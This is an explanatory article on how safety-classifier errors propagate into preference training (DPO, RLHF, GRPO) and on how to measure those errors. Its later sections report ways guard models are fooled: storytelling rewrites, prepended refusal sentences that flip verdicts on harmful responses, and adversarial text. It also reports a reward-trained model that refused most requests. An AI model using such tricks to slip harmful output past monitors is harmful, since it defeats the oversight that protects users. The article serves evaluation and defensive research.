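# How a safety classifier's errors carry over into models trained on its labels

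## Safety classifiers, preference pairs and the two kinds of error

A safety classifier is a model that labels a piece of text safe or unsafe, or gives a probability that it is harmful. Companies that run chatbots use such classifiers (also called guard models or safety judges) to filter what users send and what the chatbot replies. Developers later began using them in training too. A large language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it has no settled preference for a helpful answer over a harmful one. It learns how to behave later, from judgements that either rank one of its responses above another or give each response a score, such as 1 or 0. People can supply these judgements, but they are slow and have to be paid, so developers often use a classifier instead when judging safety.

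Safety classifiers flag some harmless responses and pass some harmful ones. When a classifier is used as a filter, each mistake affects one conversation. But if a model is trained on the classifier's labels, the mistakes become part of its training data, and it may repeat them in conversations that no classifier checks.

### From a text to a verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that several later guard models share. The classifier is itself a language model, and its input has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with a description of what each covers, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. It outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. Only the verdict on the reply matters for training.

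Behind the word lies a number. A language model gives every candidate for its next word a raw score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, read the probability of harm from the two words that matter:

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

The verdict is "unsafe" if p is at least some threshold τ, and "safe" otherwise. (*TWGuard* (2026) takes the probability of whichever word the model produced, and subtracts it from one if the word was "safe". The two readings agree so long as the model gives almost no weight to any third word.)

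Lowering the threshold τ catches more borderline harm but also flags more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. The usual value is 0.5. *Granite Guardian* (2024) uses it for its standard scores, but also reports how much harm the classifier catches when false alarms are held to 10%, 1% or 0.1% of safe texts. The best threshold can be far from 0.5. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guard models on South-East Asian languages and cultures, two well-known classifiers, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, reached their best F1 score (a single figure that balances missed harm against false alarms) at thresholds around 0.1. *PGuard* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each category of harm, and when one version of its classifier judges text responses, these range from 10% to 99%.

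Such a spread would be odd if p were a reliable probability of harm, but often it isn't. A score of 0.9 need not mean that nine in ten such responses are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models' stated confidence with how often they are right, and finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, among the most accurate classifiers in the comparison, give less reliable probabilities than their accuracy would suggest.

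Some classifiers offer only a coarse threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a classifier with a third label, "controversial", which developers can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The largest Qwen3Guard model scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, a public set of prompts, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation set. The better mode differs because the people who labelled the two sets drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places, so any error rate depends on where the labellers drew that line.

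### Two error rates

Suppose that somebody has, and that careful reviewers know the truth about 1,000 responses. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Truly unsafe | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The base rate q is the share of responses that are truly unsafe, here 200 in 1,000, or 0.20. The false positive rate a is the share of safe responses that the classifier flags: 40 in 800, or 0.05. The false negative rate b is the share of unsafe responses that it passes: 30 in 200, or 0.15. Youden's index puts the two rates together:

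J = 1 − a − b

In the example, J is 0.80. If training gives one point for each passed response and none for each flagged one, a safe response earns 1 − a on average and an unsafe one earns b, so J is how much more a safe response earns on average. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags at random, whatever share of responses it flags. If J is negative, unsafe responses earn more on average than safe ones.

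J says nothing about how common harm is, and this can mislead. In the table, 40 of the 210 flags are wrong, about one in five. Keep a and b as they are, but let only 2% of responses be unsafe. The classifier now flags 49 safe responses and 17 unsafe ones, so three flags in four are wrong. The classifier has not changed at all. (How a developer finds a and b for a real classifier, on the responses it will actually label, is a problem of its own.)

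Research on verifiers uses "false positive" and "false negative" the other way round. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether a response is correct, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a key or running tests on code. "Positive" means approved for a verifier but flagged for a safety classifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), which surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) both define a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response. A verifier's false positive rate therefore corresponds to b, and its false negative rate to a. One of the surveyed verifiers, a language model marking mathematics problems, had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so b = 0.336 and a = 0.162. J is 0.50 under either convention because it treats the two rates alike.

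### From preferences to a trained model

The commonest raw material for this late stage of training is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. To learn from pairs, developers need some assumption about where preferences come from, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and that

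P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of one unit gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three gives it 95%. Only the difference counts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses this model in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, by minimising

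loss = −average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which amounts to asking for scores under which the recorded preferences look likely. They then train the language model, π, to produce responses with high scores, by maximising

average of r(y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, the starting point of this stage, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The method is still called RLHF even when a classifier supplies some or all of the feedback.

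What β does is easiest to see from the solution. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard derivation, in which the best possible model under this objective is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training, on this account, reweights what the model could already say. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by exp(1/β): about 2.7 when β is 1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With a small β, then, even a slight difference in reward has a large effect on behaviour, whether or not the response deserved it.

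Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets rid of the reward model. The trick is to solve the last equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and to put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward term with Z cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the pairs and the two models alone:

loss = −average of log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

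DPO trains a model to make the chosen response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the reference model. The formula doesn't include the reason for a label or the labeller's confidence in it, so it treats a pair based on a classifier's mistake like any other.

A third method needs no pairs. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, a classifier or other judge gives each a reward, and the training program computes for each response an advantage:

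A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Only some versions add the KL penalty and its β. If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which, as Gupta and Joshi note, happens often even with a correct judge. But if the classifier wrongly flags one of eight safe responses, the other seven each receive an advantage of +0.38 and the flagged one receives −2.65. A group that should have left the model unchanged then pushes it strongly away from a harmless response.

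### Where the verdict enters training

Developers bring the classifier into these methods in three ways, and the same mistake has different consequences in each.

One way to use a safety classifier is to let it help decide which responses form a preference pair. NVIDIA's report on its open model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives a recipe with separate rules for harmful and harmless prompts. For a harmful prompt, the chosen response comes from a model given instructions that encourage a suitable refusal, such as pointing to a helpline if the prompt is about self-harm. The rejected response is harmful. NVIDIA obtains it either by wrapping the prompt in a jailbreak (text designed to defeat a model's safety training) or by giving a model the prompt directly and using a classifier to find harmful outputs. For a harmless prompt, the chosen response is an ordinary answer that the classifier has passed,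 and the rejected response is a needless refusal, which NVIDIA produces with refusal templates. Five open models write the candidates. After filtering, NVIDIA randomly picks one chosen and one rejected response per prompt.

The second rule is meant to prevent over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, and it also limits the effect of one kind of classifier error. When the classifier flags a good answer to a harmless prompt, that answer drops out of the candidates, but a refusal cannot replace it as the chosen response. The example is lost, which matters particularly if the lost examples cluster around one subject, because the model then sees fewer good answers about it. Harmful prompts have less protection, since a false flag can put an acceptable response on the rejected side. If the classifier misses a harmful response, that response can end up on the chosen side for either kind of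 prompt.

NVIDIA's pairs and human preference data together train a reward model, which generates reasoning about two responses and scores each for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to train the chatbot. Any error in the original verdicts therefore reaches the chatbot through the reward model, which may weaken it or extend it to new cases.

Another method starts from existing preference pairs and uses safety labels to reorder or remove them. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a public set of about 27,000 training pairs, with labels for which response is more helpful and whether each one is safe. It keeps a pair as it is if the more helpful response is safe, swaps the two responses if only the less helpful one is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. The model is then trained with ordinary DPO, with an optional margin that requires a wider gap between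 the two responses when one is safe and the other is unsafe.

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains why these rules make sense. If a penalty C is subtracted from the reward of every unsafe response, and C exceeds the largest possible difference in helpfulness, a safe response always beats an unsafe one. The swap has the same effect. Two unsafe responses both get a probability near zero, so their order hardly matters and dropping the pair loses little. A very large C in the loss makes training unstable, which is a practical reason to change the data instead and keep only a moderate margin.

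Kim and colleagues prove that their rules lead to the same optimum as a strict ban on unsafe responses, but the proof assumes that the safety labels are correct. The rules apply every label strictly, which is an advantage when the labels are right but gives a classifier's mistakes their full effect. If the classifier wrongly flags the more helpful response and passes the other, the rules reverse a correct pair, however large the difference in helpfulness. If it misses a harmful response in the chosen position, that response stays there, although the rules were meant to remove it.

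Finally, the classifier's verdict can itself be the reward in training. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a close relative of GRPO on harmful and adversarial prompts. A response earned 1 if the classifier labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. Two other judges rated the trained model almost perfectly safe, but it also refused 96.6% of requests when answering without a reasoning step, up from 12.9% before training. A high refusal rate is not a fault in itself here, because only 210 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmless. But if the rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 130 or so of those harmless prompts.

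The over-refusal came from a reward that measured only safety, not from the classifier's error rates. Even a flawless classifier would have given every refusal the full reward, because a refusal is safe. The Qwen team's second version corrected this by adding a helpfulness score and capping the reward for refusals. Refusals fell to 5.3%, while the share of safe responses, as judged by WildGuard, stayed at 98.1%. Anyone studying how classifier errors cause over-refusal has to separate their effect from that of the reward's design.

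Other developers vary the reward by type of prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) takes the reward on harmful prompts from a moderation service's harm score, a number between 0 and 1, and the reward on harmless and ambiguous prompts from a general preference model. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a safe response up to 1.5 points on a harmful prompt but only 0.5 on a merely sensitive one, where complying with the request earns another point. A continuous score needs no threshold, but it makes training depend on the classifier's probabilities. The calibration results show that these can be far off even when the classifier sorts texts well.

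In all of these arrangements, a and b measure how often the classifier errs, but not on which responses. Write s(y) for the probability that the classifier flags a particular response y. Then a is the average of s(y) over safe responses, and very different classifiers can share it. Suppose one classifier flags 5% of safe responses at random, and another flags every safe response about doses of medicine and no other safe responses. If responses about doses make up 5% of safe responses, both classifiers have a = 0.05. A model can learn to avoid the second classifier's flags by no longer discussing doses, but the first classifier's random flags give it no pattern to learn. Similarly, if a classifier reliably passes harmful responses of a certain style or subject, a model trained on its labels can learn to produce them.

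Gupta and Joshi call errors without a pattern random and the others systematic, and conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Most of that evidence comes from mathematics and code, where truth is easier to establish than in safety. A classifier with a fixed threshold is also hardly random in the strict sense, because it assigns the same text the same label each time. Its errors behave randomly only to the extent that they follow no pattern the model can learn. Which of a safety classifier's errors average out over many examples, and which does the model learn?

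## Measuring the classifier's error rates on the responses it will label

To tell which errors a model will learn, a developer needs to know how often the classifier errs on that model's responses, and on which ones. Published test results vary too much between test sets for a developer to adopt them as they are.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four classifiers on responses from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests and model responses to them. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority label was taken as correct. The test used 100 responses from a set of 300, half of them safe and half unsafe. Llama Guard 3 flagged 12% of the safe responses (a = 0.12) and missed 4% of the unsafe ones (b = 0.04). The rates were a = 0.12 and b = 0.02 for WildGuard, a = 0.10 and b = 0.50 for ShieldGemma, and a = 0.22 and b = 0.12 for a judge built for the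 HarmBench benchmark.

Llama Guard 3 misses very little on this evidence, but on two larger test sets it missed 38% of the harmful responses in one and 49% in the other (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026, *When Refusal Looks Safe*). The table compares these results with those for three other classifiers, including HaloGuard 2.0, a small model described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026). *When Refusal Looks Safe* gives recall (which is 1 − b) and F1. The values of a follow from these and the size of each test set.

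| Classifier | Test set | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | JailbreakBench sample | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| | WildGuardTest | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| | Aegis 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| WildGuard (7B) | JailbreakBench sample | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| | WildGuardTest | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| | Aegis 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict) | WildGuardTest | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
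| | Aegis 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8B) | WildGuardTest | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| | Aegis 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |

(J comes from the unrounded rates.) Other measurements of Llama Guard 3 are closer to the high figures. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that it missed 34.5% of harmful items in a mixture of prompts and responses, and *RealGuard* (2026) reports that it missed 46% of harmful responses across several test sets.

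HaloGuard 2.0 mainly misses harm in WildGuardTest, where it fails to flag nearly a third of the harmful responses, but mainly over-flags in Aegis 2.0, where it flags more than a quarter of the safe ones. Its J is the same on both test sets, and Lenin and colleagues used the same decision rule for both. However, the two sets contain different responses, and their labellers followed different policies. A classifier's error rates therefore apply only to a particular collection of responses and a particular definition of harm.

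### Sampling from the model to be trained

A better procedure is to generate responses with the model that the developer is about to train, using the prompts and settings planned for training. The classifier labels every response, and people then label a sample without seeing the classifier's labels, which might sway their judgment. Training will change the model's responses, and with them the classifier's error rates, so the developer has to repeat the measurement later.

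A plain random sample is a poor use of the labellers' time when harm is rare. If 2% of responses are unsafe, 1,000 labels yield about 20 unsafe responses, too few to measure b. The developer can instead sample more heavily where harm is likely, for instance among responses to harmful prompts, flagged responses, and passed responses with scores just below the threshold. Each labelled response then gets a weight, one divided by its chance of selection, which is the number of responses it stands for:

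a = weight of safe responses flagged / weight of all safe responses

b = weight of unsafe responses passed / weight of all unsafe responses

Suppose a model writes 100,000 responses and people label 1,000 of them, split evenly between flagged and passed (again with invented figures).

| | Responses | Labelled | Found unsafe | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 500 | 300 | 6 |
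| Passed | 97,000 | 500 | 5 | 194 |

After reweighting, the 5 unsafe responses the classifier missed represent 970 and the 300 it caught represent 1,800, so b is 0.35. The 200 safe responses it flagged represent 1,200 of about 97,000 safe responses, so a is only 0.01. Without reweighting, b would be 0.02 (5 of 305) and a would be 0.29.

The weights work only if every response has some chance of being selected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used five methods to draw harmful responses from four open models and scored the results with a judge called StrongREJECT. Human labellers then reviewed 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had scored as harmful and found only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. The researchers left out the responses that StrongREJECT had passed because most would be plain refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. This is sensible for checking reported attacks,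 but it leaves StrongREJECT's false negative rate unknown.

The same choice affects the paper's main result. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the sample, so the sample is harder than what a model would ordinarily produce in training. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench judge, for example, correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have fixed the problem for a judge called JailJudge. On Llama's responses, its chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing. The near-chance result applies to flagged responses of this kind and shouldn't be read as a general error rate.

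The judges' accuracy depended on which model wrote the responses and which attack elicited them, which is a good reason to sample from one's own model. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels, so a second classifier cannot replace human labelers.

### How many labels are enough

In *Know Thy Judge*, Llama Guard 3's b of 0.04 means that it missed 2 of 50 unsafe responses. The exact 95% interval for its true miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. If the true rate were at the upper end, two or fewer misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower end, two or more would be equally unlikely. WildGuard missed 1 of 50, with an interval from 0.05% to about 11%, so the test is too small to show which of the two misses less harm. ShieldGemma missed 25, with an interval from about 36% to 64%, which is enough to show that it is worse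 than both. Even a classifier that caught all 50 unsafe responses could plausibly have a true miss rate of up to 7%.

To estimate a b of about 0.05 to within two percentage points either way, a developer needs roughly 460 unsafe responses. At a base rate of 2%, that means labeling about 23,000 randomly sampled responses. Sampling likely harmful responses more heavily reduces this number, but only to a limited extent, because the misses are in the large group of passed responses. In the invented example, the 5 unsafe responses among 500 passed ones give an interval from 0.3% to 2.3%. Applied to all 97,000 passed responses, this puts b anywhere from 0.15 to 0.56, even if the number of unsafe responses in the flagged group is known exactly. Labeling more passed responses would narrow the range far more than labeling more flagged ones. Corrections to the training loss use a and b as inputs, so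 uncertainty about b makes the corrections uncertain too.

For weighted samples, developers can get intervals with the bootstrap, which redraws the labelled items at random, with repeats, many times and measures how much the estimate varies. Hu used 2,000 redraws. If several responses answer the same prompt, developers should redraw whole prompts rather than individual responses, because the classifier tends to make the same mistake on every response to a prompt. The bootstrap fails when a group contains no misses, because every redraw then contains none either and the interval shrinks to zero. The exact method still gives a sensible upper limit in that case.

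### Errors by category, style and wording

A single pair of rates for all responses hides patterns in the errors that a model could learn, so the developer should also report a and b for each category of harm, language and style. For example, ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and Hu found that the classifier missed most of the harms in BeaverTails, a test set with fourteen types. Its b of about 0.5 is an average over harms it was built to detect and harms it was not. But every split leaves fewer unsafe responses in each group, and with twenty groups, one 95% interval can be expected to miss the true rate by chance, so it is best to choose a few groups before looking at the results.

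The effect of style on a classifier's errors can be tested without collecting new responses. Eiras and colleagues had another language model rewrite their 100 responses as bullet points, as formal news and as storytelling, keeping the content the same. A person who relabelled the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. Storytelling still raised b from 0.12 to 0.36 for the HarmBench judge, from 0.50 to 0.70 for ShieldGemma and from 0.02 to 0.12 for WildGuard. Bullet points made little difference, and accuracy rose slightly.

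Part of this change is a shift in how readily the judge flags any response. With storytelling, the HarmBench judge's a fell from 0.22 to 0.14, so its J dropped by 0.16, less than the rise in b suggests. Llama Guard 3 moved the other way, with b falling from 0.04 to 0.02 and a rising from 0.12 to 0.18. The HarmBench judge's rise from 6 misses to 18 on the same 50 responses is too large to attribute to chance, but WildGuard's rise from 1 to 6 could be luck. Text added deliberately to mislead the judges caused more errors, and in some cases made WildGuard pass every harmful response.

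Classifiers can also learn from their training data to treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety, although a response may apologise and then give the dangerous instructions anyway. Feng and colleagues found that none of the 10,651 refusals to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, was labelled harmful. In a second dataset, 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful. A classifier trained on such data can do well by relying on refusal wording.

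To test for this shortcut, the researchers inserted one of three refusal sentences into otherwise unchanged harmful responses. They counted how often at least one of the sentences changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "unharmful". When the sentence was placed at the start of the response, this happened for 37.7% of WildGuardTest's harmful responses with WildGuard, 6.4% with Llama Guard 3 8B and 6.0% with Qwen3Guard 8B. Neutral sentences, such as one about the capital of France, changed WildGuard's verdict in only 0.7% of cases. WildGuard missed a third of these harmful responses as written, and about 70% when they began with "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request".

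Two classifiers trained on Aegis 2.0 data, which includes a wider variety of safe responses, were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to neutral sentences. This fits the explanation from training data, though the classifiers also differ in other ways. Feng and colleagues also found that switching off a small set of internal components in seven classifiers, without retraining them, cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. A developer measuring error rates should include responses in the sample that refuse first and comply later, even if the model rarely writes them yet.

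Lenin and colleagues found a related shortcut in an early version of HaloGuard 2.0, which largely judged the prompt and ignored the response. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first word, so the label could usually be guessed from the prompt. When they tested it on matched pairs, one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right, even though its average F1 was 72.8. Matched pairs are particularly important for preference training because a classifier that reads only the prompt can have a respectable a and b over a mixed sample and still be useless for choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

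Differences between languages can be larger still. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an earlier classifier that judges prompts, not responses. On a translated test set, the smaller version wrongly flagged 22% of safe prompts in English, 69% in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones, while missing fewer than 9% of harmful prompts in any group. *AfriGuard* (2026) finds that in African languages, Llama Guard models and WildGuard tend to miss harm, while other guard models tend to flag too much. A developer who measures errors only in English therefore cannot predict even which kind of error to expect in other languages.

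### Why the classifier's confidence is no substitute

A developer can estimate the number of misses with fewer labels by adding up the classifier's own probability of harm over all passed responses, but only if those probabilities are reliable. If the classifier is overconfident, the total will be too small. Hu tested six general-purpose language models as judges, all of which were overconfident, and four dedicated guard models. The guard models did better on average, but their calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was still about 13 percentage points on test sets that did not overlap with their training data.

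One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of harm by a number T fitted on labelled examples. Hu's best values of T for the general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. With T = 2.7, a stated 2% risk becomes 19%. Scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0, but it changed no verdicts, so a and b stayed the same. The fitted T also depends on Hu's test items, about half of which are harmful, so it may not suit a model whose responses are nearly all safe. Fitting T also requires trusted labels, which the developer had hoped to avoid collecting. The scores are still useful for deciding which responses people should label first.

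### When human labellers disagree

All these rates are measured against human labels, which can be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 apparent classifier errors on English benchmarks and judged the benchmark label wrong in 51.5% of them. Among the apparent misses, 77% were harmless prompts labelled harmful, such as a request for a joke about men, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms were labelling mistakes. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's b from 0.095 to 0.031.

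That correction probably makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. The developers judged the labels by the same policy they had used to train the classifier, and they reviewed only cases where the classifier and the benchmark disagreed. If both labeled a harmful prompt safe, it wasn't rechecked, so the review could remove errors from the count but hardly add any. A fairer review would also recheck a random sample of the agreements. Of 3,107 errors on responses, Lenin and colleagues attributed a smaller share to the benchmarks: 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences of policy, with some errors in both groups.

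Wrong labels distort b most when harm is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, and the classifier flags 5% of safe responses (a = 0.05) and misses 10% of unsafe ones (b = 0.10). The labellers are right 98% of the time: they label all 20 unsafe responses correctly but also call about 20 safe ones unsafe. The classifier correctly passes nearly all of those safe responses, but each counts as a miss. Its measured b is then 0.52, about five times the true figure.

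Some disagreements about labels have no right answer. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work or it complied only partially and with warnings. Someone concerned with practical danger would use a different standard. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tests guard models on implicit hate in eleven languages, and in French all three matched or exceeded the human annotators. A developer can at least have several people label each response under a written policy, report how often they agree, and compute a and b twice, counting the disputed responses first as safe and then as unsafe. If the two results are far apart, more labels will not help until someone settles the policy.

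### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Statisticians have also looked for ways to estimate error rates from the noisy labels alone. They arrange the rates in a transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label given each true label. With two labels, safe and unsafe, the matrix's four entries are 1 − a, a, b and 1 − b, so estimating it means estimating a and b.

The classifier's error rates cannot be calculated from the share of flagged responses alone, because that share equals a + Jq and all three quantities are unknown. A classifier with a = 0.05 and b = 0.15 flags 21% of responses when 20% are unsafe. A perfect classifier also flags 21% when 21% are unsafe, as does one that flags 21% of responses at random. *Dual T* (2020) explains that noisy labels alone cannot identify the matrix without further assumptions.

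The usual assumption is that errors are random, in the sense that they depend only on whether a response is truly safe. If u(y) is the probability that response y is unsafe given its text, then

P(flag | y) = a + J · u(y)

The classifier flags a response that is certainly safe with probability a, and one that is certainly unsafe with probability 1 − b. Such responses are called anchor points. To find them, the developer trains a second model to predict the classifier's flags, then picks the responses with the highest and lowest predicted probabilities. The highest is the estimate of 1 − b, and the lowest is the estimate of a. The weakness of this method is that each estimate depends on the second model's prediction for a single response.

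de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, replace the single response with a group. A selective classifier may decline to judge, and here it accepts only responses that it is confident the safety classifier would flag, subject to a minimum number. The share of flags in the accepted group estimates 1 − b. Doing the same for passed responses gives 1 − a. If the developer chooses the group on separate data, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

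(2/J) · r + √(2 ln(2/δ) / m)

where m is the number of accepted responses. The term r combines the smallest share of wrongly included responses that any group of the required size could have with a penalty for failing to find the best group. With 1,000 accepted responses and δ = 0.05, the second part is 0.086. If J is 0.8 and r is 0.02, the first part adds 0.05. This is a worst-case limit, and typical errors should be smaller. In tests on images of digits and a dataset of letters, the method's error kept falling as the data grew, while that of the anchor-point method levelled off. De Juan and colleagues warn that it may struggle when one class is rare, as harm usually is.

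The assumption of random errors is a more serious obstacle for safety classifiers, although De Juan and colleagues note that it has worked in practice even where errors may vary between examples. A classifier with a fixed threshold flags any given response with probability 0 or 1. A second model that imitates it well will find some responses that the classifier always flags and others that it always passes. Both methods then estimate a and b to be near zero, however many mistakes the classifier makes. Harmful responses in a blind spot are also indistinguishable from safe ones in this data, because the classifier has given both the same label. The methods are better suited to labels from many hurried people, who make different mistakes, than to labels from one classifier, whose mistakes are consistent.

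## From wrong verdicts to wrong preference pairs

A safety classifier judges one response at a time, but DPO learns from pairs. The simplest way to turn verdicts into pairs is to sample two responses to a prompt, run the classifier on each, and keep the pair only if the verdicts differ. The passed response becomes the chosen one and the flagged response the rejected one. Classifier mistakes can therefore reverse the order of a pair, remove a good pair, or create one that should have been discarded.

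### Which pairs survive

Suppose the classifier's errors are random and independent across the two responses. If one response is safe and the other unsafe, the pair is ordered correctly when the classifier passes the safe response and flags the unsafe one, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The pair is reversed when the classifier misjudges both responses, which has probability ab. If it misjudges only one, the two verdicts agree and the pair is dropped.

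A pair of safe responses provides no information about safety, but it stays in the preference data whenever the classifier flags exactly one of them. This happens with probability 2a(1 − a), with the 2 because either response may be the one wrongly flagged. A pair of unsafe responses stays in with probability 2b(1 − b). Both kinds of pair are spurious, because the two responses are equally safe or equally unsafe and only the classifier's error makes them look different.

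The mix also depends on the base rate. If each response is unsafe with probability q, independently of the other, then 2q(1 − q) of the sampled pairs contain one response of each kind, (1 − q)² contain two safe ones and q² contain two unsafe ones. The table combines these shares with a base rate of 0.2 and the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3 (a = 0.12, b = 0.04). The percentages and the other pair counts below are calculated from the definitions, and no experiment has measured them.

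| Pair | Chance of surviving | Share of sampled pairs | Share of kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe–unsafe, right order | (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.845 | 27.0% | 65.9% |
| Safe–unsafe, reversed | ab = 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Safe–safe (spurious) | 2a(1 − a) = 0.211 | 13.5% | 33.0% |
| Unsafe–unsafe (spurious) | 2b(1 − b) = 0.077 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

In a third of the training pairs, both responses are harmless, but the classifier has wrongly marked one as worse. Reversed pairs, which most people imagine when they think of wrong preference labels, hardly exist in this data.

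In the same test, ShieldGemma's rates were a = 0.10 and b = 0.50. At these rates, 49% of the kept pairs are right, 5% are reversed, 39% are spurious safe–safe pairs and 7% are spurious unsafe–unsafe pairs. ShieldGemma flags fewer safe responses than Llama Guard 3, but its safe–safe share is higher because it misses so much harm that half of the useful pairs drop out.

Every kept pair consists of one flagged response and one passed response, so the share of right pairs can be calculated more simply by multiplying the share of flags that are correct by the share of passes that are correct. For Llama Guard 3, this is 0.667 × 0.989, or 0.659. When harm is uncommon, nearly all passes are correct, so the share of right pairs depends almost entirely on the share of flags that are correct.

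Youden's index can therefore rank classifiers in the wrong order for this purpose. On WildGuardTest, Llama Guard 3 had a = 0.03 and b = 0.38, so its J was 0.59, compared with 0.84 on the JailbreakBench sample. But at q = 0.2, 76% of the kept pairs would be right with the WildGuardTest rates, compared with 66% with the JailbreakBench rates. The WildGuardTest rates would also yield fewer right pairs, 19 per 100 sampled instead of 27.

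### The same classifier on a safer model

The base rate matters more than any of these differences between classifiers. Kim and colleagues had people label responses to 100 test prompts, many of them harmful, and found that 43% of the starting model's responses were safe. After training with SafeDPO, which reorders existing pairs by safety label, 94.3% were safe. The base rates of unsafe responses were therefore 0.57 and 0.057. The table applies Llama Guard 3's rates of a = 0.12 and b = 0.04 to both, and to two other values of q.

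| Base rate q | Sampled pairs kept | Right | Reversed | Spurious safe–safe | Spurious unsafe–unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 48% | 86% | 0.5% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 41% | 66% | 0.4% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 0.057 | 28% | 33% | 0.2% | 67% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 24% | 14% | 0.1% | 86% | under 0.1% |

Kim and colleagues trained on a fixed set of pairs, but many developers train in rounds, sampling new pairs from the improved model each time. If the classifier stayed the same, such a developer's pairs would go from mostly right to mostly spurious, because the model would produce fewer unsafe responses as training progressed.

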